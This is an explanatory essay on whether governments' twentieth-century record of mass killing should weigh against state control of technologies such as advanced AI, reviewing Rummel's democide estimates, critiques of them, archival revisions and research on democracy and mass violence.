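# Whether the state's historical record of mass violence should weigh against government control of powerful technologies

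## What is the argument against trusting governments with dangerous technology?

During the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of unarmed people by shooting them, working them to death in camps, and seizing their food so that they starved. Some writers argue from this history that the organisations that did most of the killing should not also hold the most dangerous tools, in which they now include advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

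People use the key terms in this dispute loosely. A state is the organisation that claims the sole right to use force in a territory, and its government is the people and offices that run it. Mass killing is the intentional killing of large numbers of unarmed people. A powerful technology is one that could kill very many people or let its holder dominate others, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

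### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. States committed most of the mass killing of the last century.
2. They did so because they held concentrated power: a few people commanded the army, the police and often the food supply, and nobody else could stop them.
3. A powerful technology adds to the power of whoever controls it.
4. So government control of such a technology carries a risk of mass killing, and that risk must count against it.

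The best-known count of people killed by states, by the political scientist R. J. Rummel, is well above a hundred million. Counting can settle whether states did most of the killing, but it is harder to show that concentrated power caused it. Every state concentrates power to some degree, yet most governments in most years have not killed on this scale, so power can't be the whole explanation; somebody also had to want the killing. A defender of the argument can accept this and make the weaker claim that concentrated power allowed those who wanted to kill to do so by the millions. On this view, it is prudent to limit what any officeholder could do, since nobody knows who will hold office in thirty years.

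The premise about technology applies to power in general, not only to governments. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* makes an extreme version of the argument. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.) The essay argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance in which no single bad actor can do too much damage, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition. In its example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first one, and nobody can stop the head of the programme from seizing power. The essay reaches the same conclusion whether a democracy or a totalitarian state builds ASI first.

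But by the same reasoning, a chief executive with a superintelligence is as dangerous as a president with one. The premise alone therefore supports distrust of every holder, and only the history in the first two steps singles out governments. The premise may not fit some technologies at all, such as cheap rifles, which armed rebels as well as armies.

The four steps don't compare government control with the alternatives, so the argument's strength depends a good deal on what "must count against it" means. In the mildest sense, the record is one reason among others, to be weighed against whatever government control would do for safety or defence. Someone could accept every premise in this sense and still favour a government programme because leaving the technology to rival companies or criminals looked worse.

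Other writers use the record to argue that government control should be presumed wrong until someone shows otherwise. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, attributes a passage making this argument to the economist Robert Higgs. It lists events for which anarchists were not responsible: the genocide of the Armenians, the deliberate starvation of millions of Ukrainians, the Nazi death camps, the bombing of German and Japanese cities, and the Great Leap Forward. Higgs concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who trust the state. The comparison is lopsided because anarchists have seldom governed anyone and had no air force with which to bomb cities. The list is still awkward for defenders of democracy, since elected governments bombed the German and Japanese cities.

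The most ambitious claim is that, given this record, no benefit could justify the risk of government control. A death toll alone, however large, can't establish this, because one would have to show that government control is worse than every alternative. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok tries to show this for the special case of a world government with powers of total surveillance.

### Five degrees of government control

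"Government control" can mean at least five arrangements, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. A government can set rules for a technology, require licenses for it, own it, operate it, or be its only permitted user. Each arrangement gives the government more power over the technology than the one before.

A government can set rules for what private developers must or must not do. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the US congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It would require companies to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, according to HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*. Licensing goes further by requiring permission to proceed at all. The operator of an American nuclear power station, for instance, needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

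A government that owns part or all of an enterprise does not necessarily command it. Under a 2025 agreement, the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its common stock and took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Under operation, a public body runs the technology itself. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* holds up as a model the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that generates electricity. Its origins were military. During the First World War, the United States needed an ingredient for explosives, and the available process for making it used enormous amounts of electricity, so President Woodrow Wilson had work begin on a dam at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Congress later rejected Henry Ford's bid for the site, and the TVA extended public control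 over the region's power.

Exclusive use is the highest level of government control, in which the government has the technology and forbids it to everyone else. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, since a private company may build parts for a warhead but may not keep one.

The historical argument applies most strongly to operation and exclusive use, because these most clearly add to the government's power. A government that operates a technology directly controls the equipment and staff. If it also has exclusive use, no company, university or local authority has anything comparable, and outsiders may be unable to find out what the government is doing. Setting rules adds much less to its power. For example, a law that makes companies install a shutdown procedure lets officials stop a model but not use it against the population.

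Licensing and ownership are harder to classify. An official who can refuse a licence can also favour friends and punish critics, which is a real power but far less than the power to commit a massacre. A government that holds a majority of the votes in a company can direct it, while a passive shareholding only brings in money. Some arrangements fall between the two. Under a "golden share", which Kim lists among current proposals for AI, the government can veto a decision that threatens public safety but does not direct the work.

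The scale leaves out purchasing, though. A government can use a technology without any of these five arrangements by buying it, so keeping AI companies private does not keep their products away from armies and police forces. Anyone who uses the historical argument to defend private development has to explain what would stop a dangerous government from buying the technology, or from seizing the company if it wanted more than the company would sell.

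In practice, opponents of government control treat degrees of control differently. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. Yet he accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation as sensible ways to deal with the risks of AI. His case rests mostly on competition, innovation and free speech, so a reader can reach the same position without considering mass killing. A reader who does start from mass killing can coherently draw the line elsewhere, treating the record as decisive against exclusive government use but as only a minor consideration against government rules.

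### Hobbes, Locke and Madison

Long before nuclear weapons existed, philosophers disagreed about whether one overwhelming power makes people safer. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), published at the end of the English civil wars, that it does.

Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is ever secure. Two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so striking first is the reasonable way to stay safe. Without a common power to keep everyone in awe, the result is a war of every man against every man. Hobbes used "war" to mean a lasting, known readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting. That readiness makes farming, building and navigation pointless, because people cannot count on keeping what they produce. Promises do not help, since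 nobody can enforce them. Hobbes concluded that the only way out is for everyone to give all their power to one man or one assembly.

Hobbes considered the objection that people under an unlimited ruler live at the mercy of that ruler's passions. He replied that the worst any government can do to the people in general is barely noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He also argued that rulers have no interest in harming their subjects, because a ruler's own strength depends on theirs. Finally, he argued that anyone who thinks the sovereign too powerful and wants to limit it must set up a greater power, which would be open to the same objection.

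The history of the twentieth century counts against the first two of these replies. Nobody could call the starvation of millions of peasants barely noticeable, and a government that starves its peasants also weakens itself. Hobbes may have been right about rulers' interests but wrong to expect rulers to follow them. He also admitted that his remedy did not extend to relations between states, where sovereigns face one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on each other. He found this tolerable because it kept their subjects in work, but he was writing three centuries before a war between two sovereigns could destroy both countries within hours.

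John Locke took the opposite side from Hobbes a generation later, though his declared opponent was Robert Filmer, who had defended the divine right of kings. *A Political Treatise for the Ages* explains that Locke wrote the *Two Treatises of Government* in exile, against the absolutist leanings of Charles II and James II and the theories behind them. He published it in 1689.

Locke argued that people set up governments to escape a state of nature in which everyone is judge in their own case. An absolute monarch, however, is still judge in his own case. His subjects can take each other to court but have nobody to appeal to against him, so with respect to him they remain in the state of nature. They are also worse off than before, because they have given up the means of defending themselves. Locke wrote that people who accept this bargain take care against polecats and foxes but are content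 to be devoured by lions. He thought it far worse to face the arbitrary will of one man who commands 100,000 others than that of 100,000 men who each act alone.

This is nearly the modern argument, with soldiers in place of technology. Locke still wanted a government, but one that rules by published laws, with a legislature whose members must obey the laws they make and whom the people can remove if they betray their trust. He made one large exception, and nuclear weapons fall within it. He left war, peace and dealings with foreigners to the prudence of whoever is in charge, because these matters depend too much on what the foreigners do for standing laws to direct them.

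James Madison had a practical answer to Hobbes's puzzle about who limits the limiter. In February 1788, during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, he wrote in *The Federalist 51* that the difficulty was to first "enable the government to controul the governed" and then oblige it to control itself. Elections are the main safeguard, but Madison thought experience had taught the need for "auxiliary precautions". He proposed dividing the government into departments, rather than setting a greater power over it, and giving the people in each department the legal means and personal motive to resist the others, so that ambition would counteract ambition.

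Much of the essay is about how to arrange this. Judges and the executive must not depend on the legislature for their pay. The legislature, which is the strongest branch in a republic, should be split into two houses elected in different ways. The state and federal governments will check each other. Madison worried about voters as well as officials, because a majority with a common interest can oppress a minority by democratic means. He thought an unjust majority would rarely form in a large country with many different interests.

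Madison's scheme depends on each part of the government having the means to resist the others. Rules and licences for a dangerous technology fit this scheme fairly easily, because a legislature can write them and a court can review them. The scheme is poorly suited to a secret programme that answers to one department and has exclusive use of a technology nobody else can match.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier, in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), apply the old dilemma to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's image of a narrow corridor in which the state's capacity and the people's liberty balance each other. AGI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction, toward a "despotic Leviathan" with greatly enhanced surveillance and control, or toward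 an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its legitimacy.

### The main replies

Critics of the historical argument make two main replies. The first, closer to Madison, is that accountable institutions make mass violence less likely, so the combined toll of all states is a poor guide to how a government that faces elections, courts and a free press will behave. The second, closer to Hobbes, is that private development is also dangerous. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that does not belong in the hands of oligarchs, and Higdon, in *The CEO and the Spy*, objects that commercial control puts military and intelligence matters beyond democratic accountability.

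The question is pressing in 2026 because American politicians and AI executives are discussing several of the five degrees of control. In March Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, as Futurism reported. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed that the public own half of each major AI company, according to HeadTopics. When *TIME* asked President Donald Trump about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape.

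## How many people did states kill in the twentieth century?

Nobody knows the number to within tens of millions. *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of Rummel's *Death by Government* (1994), puts it at almost 170 million people from 1900 to 1987, and conceivably near 360 million. In 2005 Rummel raised his total for the whole century to 262 million. Yet researchers who use the Soviet archives put deaths from Soviet repression at a small fraction of his figure for that country. Some of this disagreement comes from poor sources, but much of it is about which deaths count as killings.

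### What Rummel counted, and how

Rummel coined "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting on policy or on orders from the top. He wanted a wider word than "genocide". The UN Genocide Convention of 1948 concerns attempts to destroy a national, racial, ethnic or religious group, so it does not cover a government that shoots its critics or kills villagers at random to fill a quota.

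He read "intentional" broadly and included deaths that resulted from officials' reckless disregard for people's lives, such as deaths from labour camps, deportations and the seizure of peasants' food. He also counted deaths from bombing that targeted a city's inhabitants. He left out soldiers who died in battle, people executed for ordinary capital crimes such as murder, and civilians who died in attacks on military targets.

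Rummel also defined "government" broadly. His *Democratic Peace Q&A* (2005) applies the term to any body that controls a territory and its people, including a rebel army or a warlord's forces. By this definition, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were democide if the attackers belonged to an organisation that ruled territory, and "plain murder" otherwise. The definition is also why he attributes about 3.5 million of the deaths in his count to the Chinese communists before 1949, when they were still fighting for power.

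Rummel based his numbers on other people's estimates, more than 8,100 of them from over a thousand sources. He broke each government's killing into the smallest pieces he could, such as the deaths in one country's labour camps in a single year, and looked for a low, a middle and a high figure for each. When sources differed, he took the lowest low, the highest high and the average of the middle figures. For example, if some sources gave low, middle and high figures of 1 million, 2 million and 4.6 million for a year's camp deaths, and others gave 850,000, 2.5 million and 3.5 million, he would use 850,000, 2.25 million and 4.6 million. If he had only a high figure, he halved it to get a low one, and if he had only a low figure, he doubled it to get a high one.

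He then added up all the low estimates and all the high estimates. He reasoned that the low estimates were unlikely to all be right, so the true toll almost certainly lay above their sum, and by the same logic below the sum of the high estimates. This gave a worldwide range of 76.5 million to 359 million deaths.

Rummel chose his middle figure within that range by judgement, relying mainly on the sources he found most scholarly and taking a simple average only for some subtotals. His results appear precise to the nearest thousand only because they are sums of many rough numbers. He wrote that he would be amazed if later research came within 10 percent of them.

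| Government | Years | Rummel's middle figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1917–87 | 61.9 million |
| Communist China (without the famine of 1958–62) | 1949–87 | 35.2 million |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–45 | 20.9 million |
| Nationalist China | 1928–49 | 10.2 million |
| Japan | 1936–45 | 6.0 million |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1975–79 | 2.0 million |

The Soviet Union and Communist China account for well over half of the 1994 total. A factor-of-two error in the estimate for either country would therefore change the world figure by tens of millions, while the same error for a smaller country would hardly change it.

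### From 174 million to 262 million

By 2005, Rummel's total for the century was 174 million deaths. Rummel (2005), *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*, consists of two emails he sent twelve days apart. In them he raised the total to 262 million by adding 38 million for a Chinese famine and 50 million for colonial rule.

The famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China in a few years while forcing the peasants into communes. Rummel had estimated 27 million deaths but left them out of his count because he thought the leadership had blundered. In his account, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, Beijing exported grain it believed to be spare, and the party began to import food when an investigating team found mass starvation. He had considered it a close call, and his rule was to leave deaths out when there was a serious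 argument on both sides.

Then he read Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography of Mao, which persuaded him that Mao had known about the starvation from the beginning and did not care. He reclassified the famine as murder and adopted the biography's death toll. So about 27 million of the 38 million come from his changed view of what Mao knew, and the other 11 million come from a higher estimate of how many people died.

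Many China specialists have criticised the biography's use of sources, but the case for counting the famine deaths doesn't depend on that book. In the summer of 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticised the Great Leap, and officials kept taking grain from hungry villages. Ignorance is a weak excuse for leaders who punish people for bringing bad news. Rummel's definition already covered deaths caused by reckless disregard for life, so he could have included these without deciding that Mao wanted them.

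A separate question is whether deaths from state recklessness should count the same as shootings. In *Soviet Repression Statistics*, the economist Michael Ellman (2002) takes up the historian Stephen Wheatcroft's distinction between murder and manslaughter. Shootings by the secret police were murder because the state had decided on those deaths, while the deaths of deported families for whom nobody had arranged food or shelter were closer to manslaughter. Ellman counts both groups as victims of repression. He finds famine victims harder to classify and treats their inclusion as a matter of judgement, heavily influenced by political opinion. Rummel, by contrast, counted about 5 million famine deaths in Ukraine as deliberate because, he argued, Stalin's officials had seized the food and blocked any more from coming in.

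Any table of state killing should probably list famine deaths separately. There are too many to leave out, but they differ too much from executions to be counted with them, and a reader who sees only a combined total can't tell what its compiler assumed about intent.

The colonial addition has weaker support than the 1994 total, which drew on thousands of separate estimates. Rummel's old figure of 870,000 for European colonies was surely too low, because he had almost entirely missed the Congo Free State, the private domain of King Leopold II of Belgium. After reading about it, he accepted an estimate of 10 million deaths there and concluded that forced labour had also killed on a vast scale across the rest of colonial Africa and Asia. The emails do not break down the remaining 40 million. Rummel also dated the Congo deaths from 1885, so some of them belong to the nineteenth century. The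 50 million is best read as a guess that colonial rule was far deadlier than earlier genocide scholars had recognised, and that guess may well be right.

### Harff and Dulić on the sources

Barbara Harff, a political scientist who has compiled her own lists of genocides, reviewed *Death by Government* critically in 1996 and returned to it in 2017. She objected that Rummel chose numbers "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". To critics who made the same charge, Rummel replied that his middle figure for the world, 169 million, was much closer to his low of 76.5 million than to his high of 359 million.

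The arithmetic is correct, but it only partly answers the charge. Ratios are more informative than distances when a range is this wide, and by ratio Rummel's figure is almost exactly in the centre. It is a little over twice the low estimate, and the high estimate is a little over twice his figure. For Communist China, where his range runs from 6 million to nearly 103 million, the middle figure is closer to the high by ratio, at about six times the low and about a third of the high. Being closer to the low estimates is also a weak defence if the high ones are worthless.

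Harff also thought the concept was too broad, and that Rummel could have given researchers more useful data by separating genocide, ethnic war and state terror, which have different causes. The choice of category changes the total by millions even for a single well-documented regime. Harff puts the victims of Nazi genocide at about 5.5 million, most of them Jews, while Rummel attributed 16.3 million deaths to Nazi genocide and 20.9 million to Nazi democide. In 1988 Harff and Ted Robert Gurr counted at most 16 million victims of genocide and political mass murder worldwide since the Second World War. Rummel objected that this was less than half of the number he attributed to the Chinese Communist Party alone.

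She later judged Rummel more kindly, writing that reliable global data of this kind are impossible to get and that he did what a careful researcher can do, which is to report ranges. She had faced the same difficulty with Cambodia, where she first used estimates of 1.9 million to 3 million dead, then came down to 1.2 or 1.3 million after reading a CIA demographic study. She also saw the value of a category as broad as democide, which avoids the dispute with scholars who had argued that the Khmer Rouge could not have committed genocide because killers and victims were both Khmer.

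Tomislav Dulić made a more damaging criticism in *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), where he checked Rummel's work on communist Yugoslavia against its sources. He found that the estimates rested largely on hearsay and on unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. Rummel's middle figures were much too high compared with demographic research, and they contradicted his own data on how many people were missing from the Yugoslav population.

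Dulić also rejected the assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. They do if the errors are independent, as when many people guess the weight of an ox. But if ten exiles repeat the same rumour in their books, the tenth book adds no information, and including it in the average only pulls the result toward the rumour. Rummel's rule against this was to use only one of any two estimates that shared a source, which works only if the researcher can tell where each author got the number. Rummel also deliberately included partisan sources to find the highest and lowest figures anyone had claimed. This makes sense for setting a range, but it can distort the central estimate if those sources influence that too.

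Rummel denied that the Yugoslav case had wider implications. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answered that it might well have them, because the fault lay in Rummel's method, and that Rummel had avoided the central question of whether his sources were reliable. Dulić left open whether a proper revision would change the overall results much. The Soviet Union is a far more important test than Yugoslavia, since Rummel's figure for Tito's government is only about 1.1 million out of a total of 169 million.

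### What the Soviet and Chinese archives changed

Rummel did his Soviet research before outsiders could see the secret police's records, which became available around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Using those records, Ellman estimates that repression killed about 3 to 3.5 million people from 1921 onward: about a million were shot, 1 to 1.5 million died during or after deportation, and perhaps a million died as prisoners. Rummel's Soviet total is nearly twenty times as large.

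Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. Ellman's figure leaves out famine, the killings of 1918 to 1920, and foreigners who died in Soviet hands. Population statistics suggest about 10 million more deaths between 1926 and 1939 than normal death rates would have produced, mostly from famine. Counting the famine of the early 1930s as state killing therefore brings the Soviet total to over 10 million.

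Definitions can't account for the rest. Rummel estimated that the forced-labour camps alone killed almost 40 million people over some seventy years. Ellman estimated that courts and police sentenced 17 to 18 million people to prisons, colonies and camps between 1930 and 1956, and that the state deported about 6 million more. Even if all of them had died, the toll would be well below Rummel's figure, and most of them survived.

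The archives also have gaps, as Ellman acknowledges. Camp bosses released prisoners who were about to die, which saved food and guards and improved the camp's mortality figures. In April 1943 the head of the camp system forbade his officials to count these prisoners among the camp dead. The execution statistics also omit some massacres, including the killing of Polish prisoners at Katyn. The police recorded 681,692 shootings for 1937 and 1938, the worst years of Stalin's terror. Allowing for the gaps, Ellman estimates that repression killed 950,000 to 1.2 million people in those two years.

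Others think his estimate is too low. The historian Robert Conquest, in *Excess Deaths in the Soviet Union*, accepts the documents as genuine but doubts that they are complete. He notes that the head of the Russian archives and a representative of the security ministry both gave a rough figure of 1.75 million executions in those two years. The economist Steven Rosefielde, in *Documented Homicides and Excess Deaths*, notes that police records show about 1.2 million people in camps and labour colonies, while the Census Board's figure was 2.75 million. He adds that if officials failed to register many births, excess deaths from 1927 to 1936 could reach 12.5 million, because children who were never registered could also die unrecorded.

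Conquest's total for 1926 to 1939 was perhaps 16 to 18 million, far below Rummel's 61.9 million for the Soviet period. Rummel was still using that figure in 2005, well over a decade after the archives began to open. Replacing it with Ellman's 3.5 million would lower Rummel's 1994 world total from 169 million to about 111 million.

By contrast, research on China has raised estimates of the famine toll. The journalist Yang Jisheng, who gathered records from provincial archives, put it at about 36 million. The historian Frank Dikötter, who also used local party archives, estimated at least 45 million. Both figures are far above Rummel's original estimate of 27 million. Some demographers put the toll as low as about 15 million. Demographic estimates vary because they depend on assumptions about how many deaths officials failed to register and what the death rate would have been in normal years.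 Small changes in either assumption move the result by millions.

Dikötter also found evidence that officials and militia beat or tortured at least 2.5 million of the victims to death. People were killed for hiding food or failing to work, which suggests that the famine was not simply a planning error. The evidence for Mao's other campaigns is much poorer, and nobody has been able to count deaths in the Chinese camps as Ellman and his colleagues did for the Soviet ones. Rummel's figure of 35.2 million may or may not be as inflated as his Soviet figure was.

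### Battles, murders and armed groups

Rummel compared his totals with deaths in battle, which he put at about 38.5 million for all international and civil wars from 1900 to 1987 (34 million in his 2005 estimate). By his 1994 figures, governments killed more than four unarmed people for every person who died in battle. Replacing Rummel's Soviet figure with Ellman's lowers the ratio to just under three to one.

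Adding the usual death tolls for wars to these totals would count many people twice. Historians often say that the Second World War killed 40 to 60 million people, but Rummel estimated that only about 15 million died in battle and military action. Most of the others died in massacres, camps and reprisals, and he had already counted them as democide.

Ordinary murder is harder to compare because few countries kept good records in the first half of the century. The United Nations now estimates about 450,000 homicides a year, or roughly 6 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a world of 3 billion people, about the century's average, would have had about 18 million murders in a hundred years. The real rate may have been higher, but it would need to have been about six times as high for murders to reach even the reduced total of 111 million.

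Rummel's data include almost no killing by non-state groups, partly because he counts a rebel army that holds a province as a government. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden separates killings by governments from those by non-state groups. Its data on "one-sided violence" begin in 1989 and cover the deliberate killing of at least 25 civilians in a year by a government or a formally organised armed group. In the first sixteen years of the data, rebel groups were on the whole more violent than governments. Governments killed relatively few civilians except in the handful of years with a mass killing, above all 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide.

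The Uppsala figures exclude people whom governments kill in custody, so they would leave out much of the killing in Stalin's prisons. They would also leave out famine deaths. Another recent collection, the Targeted Mass Killing dataset, starts in 1946 and covers killings intended to destroy or terrorise a particular group. Neither dataset can replace Rummel's count for the years before 1945.

### The lowest defensible total

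Even a reader who distrusts Rummel can reach a minimum of about 25 million people killed by adding the lowest figures for four governments and leaving out China's famine and the colonies. Rummel's low estimates are about 15 million for Nazi Germany and about 6 million for Communist China. Ellman's lower figure for the Soviet Union is 3 million, and the demographic study that Harff came to prefer for Cambodia gives 1.2 million. A stricter reader could reach a lower total, but only by excluding prisoners whom guards starved to death.

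So states killed tens of millions of people by any reasonable definition. It is less certain that they killed more people than died in battle, because 25 million is below both of Rummel's figures for battle deaths. But that total covers only these four governments, and adding his original figure of 27 million for China's famine would more than double it.

The ranking of the worst governments is even less certain. Rummel put the Soviet Union far ahead of Nazi Germany, and in 2005 he moved Mao above both. If we use the archival figures and leave out famine, Nazi Germany killed several times as many people as the Soviet Union, in a much shorter time. The order changes again if we count only each government's own citizens. Most victims of the Nazis were foreigners, and Ellman notes that Soviet repression killed far more Soviet citizens than the Nazis killed Germans.

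## Which governments killed, and what restrained the others?

None of the six deadliest governments in Rummel's count was a democracy. He attributed only about 2 million of the almost 170 million deaths he counted to democracies, and nearly all of those victims were foreigners who died in wartime. Accountable institutions are one possible explanation. But democracies also tend to be richer than other countries and to have fewer civil wars, and they seldom elect fanatics, so their institutions may not explain the whole difference.

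### The Power Principle

Rummel thought the explanation was power. According to his "Power Principle", the more arbitrary power a government has, the more wars it starts and the more unarmed people it kills. He thought rulers could commit mass murder only if they already had absolute or nearly absolute power, but he did not think power supplied the motive. In his account, a war, a coup attempt or an assassination gives rulers their excuse, and hatred or ideology determines whom they kill.

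He also explained why limited power should prevent killing. In a democracy, churches, unions, companies, parties and government departments pursue competing interests, and most people have conflicting loyalties because they belong to several groups. A leader who wanted to murder part of the population would have to unite many officials behind the plan, and any of them might tell a journalist. This assumes that mass killing needs many willing people, which may stop being true if AI can do the work of officials and soldiers.

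To test the principle, Rummel listed 432 governments that ruled states between 1900 and 1987. He counted a new government whenever a country's political system changed, so the Kaiser's monarchy, the Weimar Republic and Hitler's dictatorship count as three. He found evidence that 141 of the governments had committed democide. He then scored governments' power from 0 (most democratic) to 18 (most totalitarian) and compared the scores with how many people they had killed.

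Across 214 regimes, the power score had a correlation of 0.55 with killing at home, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rummel used the logarithm of the death tolls so that the Soviet Union and China would not dominate the result. He also tested 24 possible explanations together, including wealth, ethnic diversity, war and rebellion. Six accounted for almost three-quarters of the variation in total killing, and the square of the power score was the best predictor, so killing rose more and more steeply toward the totalitarian end of the scale. The score did not predict the killing of foreigners.

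These results look stronger than they are. Rummel chose the six explanations partly because they made theoretical sense to him, and a model built this way usually fits its own data better than new cases. He also defined totalitarian regimes as those that try to impose an ideology or a plan on all of society, so his score mixes how much power rulers have with what they want to do with it.

Harff objects that many dictatorships never commit murder on this scale. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. She thinks power permits mass violence but is not its root cause, and she attributes the largest death tolls to rulers trying to remake society according to an ideology.

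### Institutions, war and wealth

Comparing only countries that are already in crisis helps separate the effects of institutions from those of war. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or its rivals later committed genocide or "politicide", the destruction of a group because of its politics. Her definition set no minimum number of deaths and included the killing of about 900 Iranian Baha'is. She then looked for conditions present a year before the killing began that distinguished these 35 crises from the other 91.

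| Condition in a country already in crisis | Odds ratio | Chance of genocide or politicide if it is the only risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six below | – | 2.8% |
| Autocracy | 3.5 | 9.0% |
| An earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 | 9.0% |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 | 7.0% |
| Rulers drawn mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.6 | 6.9% |
| Rulers whose ideology justifies persecuting some category of people | 2.6 | 6.9% |
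| A high level of upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 | 4.7% |

Harff found that autocracy multiplied the odds of genocide or politicide by 3.5, the largest effect of the six risk factors, even after allowing for ideology and past upheaval. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The risks also compound. With high upheaval and little trade, the chance was 11 percent in a full or partial democracy and 30 percent in an autocracy, and it reached 90 percent when all six risk factors were present.

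With only 35 cases, these estimates are rough. The result for ideology, for example, is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The model also failed to identify nine of the 35 crises that led to genocide or politicide.

Full democracies rarely have such crises at all, a benefit that Harff's design leaves out. Partial democracies, especially poor ones, are more likely than autocracies to have them. An autocracy that becomes only partly democratic may therefore raise its risk of a crisis while lowering the risk that a crisis ends in genocide. Harff later wrote that failed attempts to democratise had contributed directly to mass murder in Rwanda and Burundi.

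*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that governments were significantly more likely to commit mass killings when they were fighting guerrillas. It counted a mass killing when at least 50,000 people died by intentional violence within five years. The risk was greatest when the guerrillas had strong local support or posed a major military threat. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and depend on local people for supplies, so a government may attack those people instead. An elected government that is losing a guerrilla war has the same incentive.

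The effect of wealth is harder to separate from that of democracy. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) covers 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998, with no fixed minimum number of deaths. It compares countries decade by decade, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. More democratic countries had fewer mass killings, but the difference was not statistically significant once the paper controlled for income.

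The exception was countries that scored a perfect 10 on the democracy scale throughout a decade. They were about 11 percentage points less likely to have a mass killing, compared with an average risk of 17 percent. Democracy was also associated with much smaller death tolls. The most democratic quarter of the sample accounted for 0.1 percent of the deaths.

The sample contains few poor democracies with which to test the effect of wealth. Of the 210 country-decades in the most democratic quarter, only twelve were in the poorer half of the sample, and five of those included a mass killing. Rich countries allow a better comparison. In the richest quarter of the sample, mass killings occurred in 11 percent of country-decades under the least democratic governments and 4 percent under the most democratic. Wealth therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, although the 11 percent figure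 comes from just 36 country-decades.

Missing data may make democracy look less protective than it is. Easterly and colleagues left out Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Rwanda in 1994 because they lacked complete figures on income or democracy. They also point out that dictatorships are better at hiding massacres from historians.

The political scientists Christian Davenport and David Armstrong found a similar threshold for repression more generally when they compared 147 countries from 1976 to 1996. A somewhat higher democracy score made no detectable difference to how much governments abused their citizens until a country passed a certain level, after which repression fell as democracy increased.

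Adjusting for other causes can also hide part of the effect of institutions. Elections may keep fanatics out of office and settle disputes before they become wars. If so, a study that compares only countries with the same ideology and the same amount of war leaves out two of the ways democracy saves lives.

The statistics could also exaggerate how much killing democracy prevents, because killing may affect institutions. Uzonyi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Genocide, politicide, and the prospects of democratization since 1900*, argue that a government's past atrocities are a key factor in whether its country later becomes democratic. If rulers who have killed cling to power because they fear punishment, some countries are autocracies partly because of that killing.

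These studies also do not show which check on governments matters most. Both Harff and Easterly's team used scores from the Polity project, which rates how openly a country chooses its leaders and how far other institutions constrain them. The scores do not separately measure the contributions of courts, newspapers or soldiers who disobey orders.

### What stronger armies do

Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, asks whether a government becomes more or less likely to kill civilians as it gets better at fighting. Either is plausible, because a weak army may lose control of its soldiers and be unable to tell rebels from bystanders, while a strong one has better means of killing civilians if its government wants them dead. Chae examined 60 governments that fought 195 rebel groups between 1990 and 2011, recording whether each government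 deliberately killed at least 25 civilians in a year.

Greater military capacity was associated with more killing of civilians by autocracies and less by democracies. This is good evidence for the reply that accountable institutions matter, because it suggests they affect how governments use additional power. But when the victims belonged to an ethnic group excluded from political power, greater capacity was associated with more killing by both kinds of government.

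Chae's example is Sri Lanka, which in 2009 spent more than thirty times as much on its military as Somalia did. Near the end of its war against the Tamil Tigers, a separatist rebel group, the army shelled an area close to a zone it had declared safe, killing or wounding 430 Tamil civilians in two days.

All of this evidence concerns conventional forces, in which thousands of people have to carry out orders. It can't show how a democracy would behave with a technology that gave it overwhelming power over everyone else.

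### People outside the electorate

Easterly and colleagues found that more democratic countries were more likely to commit mass killings in the nineteenth century (a correlation of 0.42) but less likely to in the twentieth (-0.16). The earlier pattern arose largely because the more democratic countries were building empires. Most victims of democracies could not vote, whether they lived in overseas colonies or, like Native Americans, in territory the government claimed as its own.

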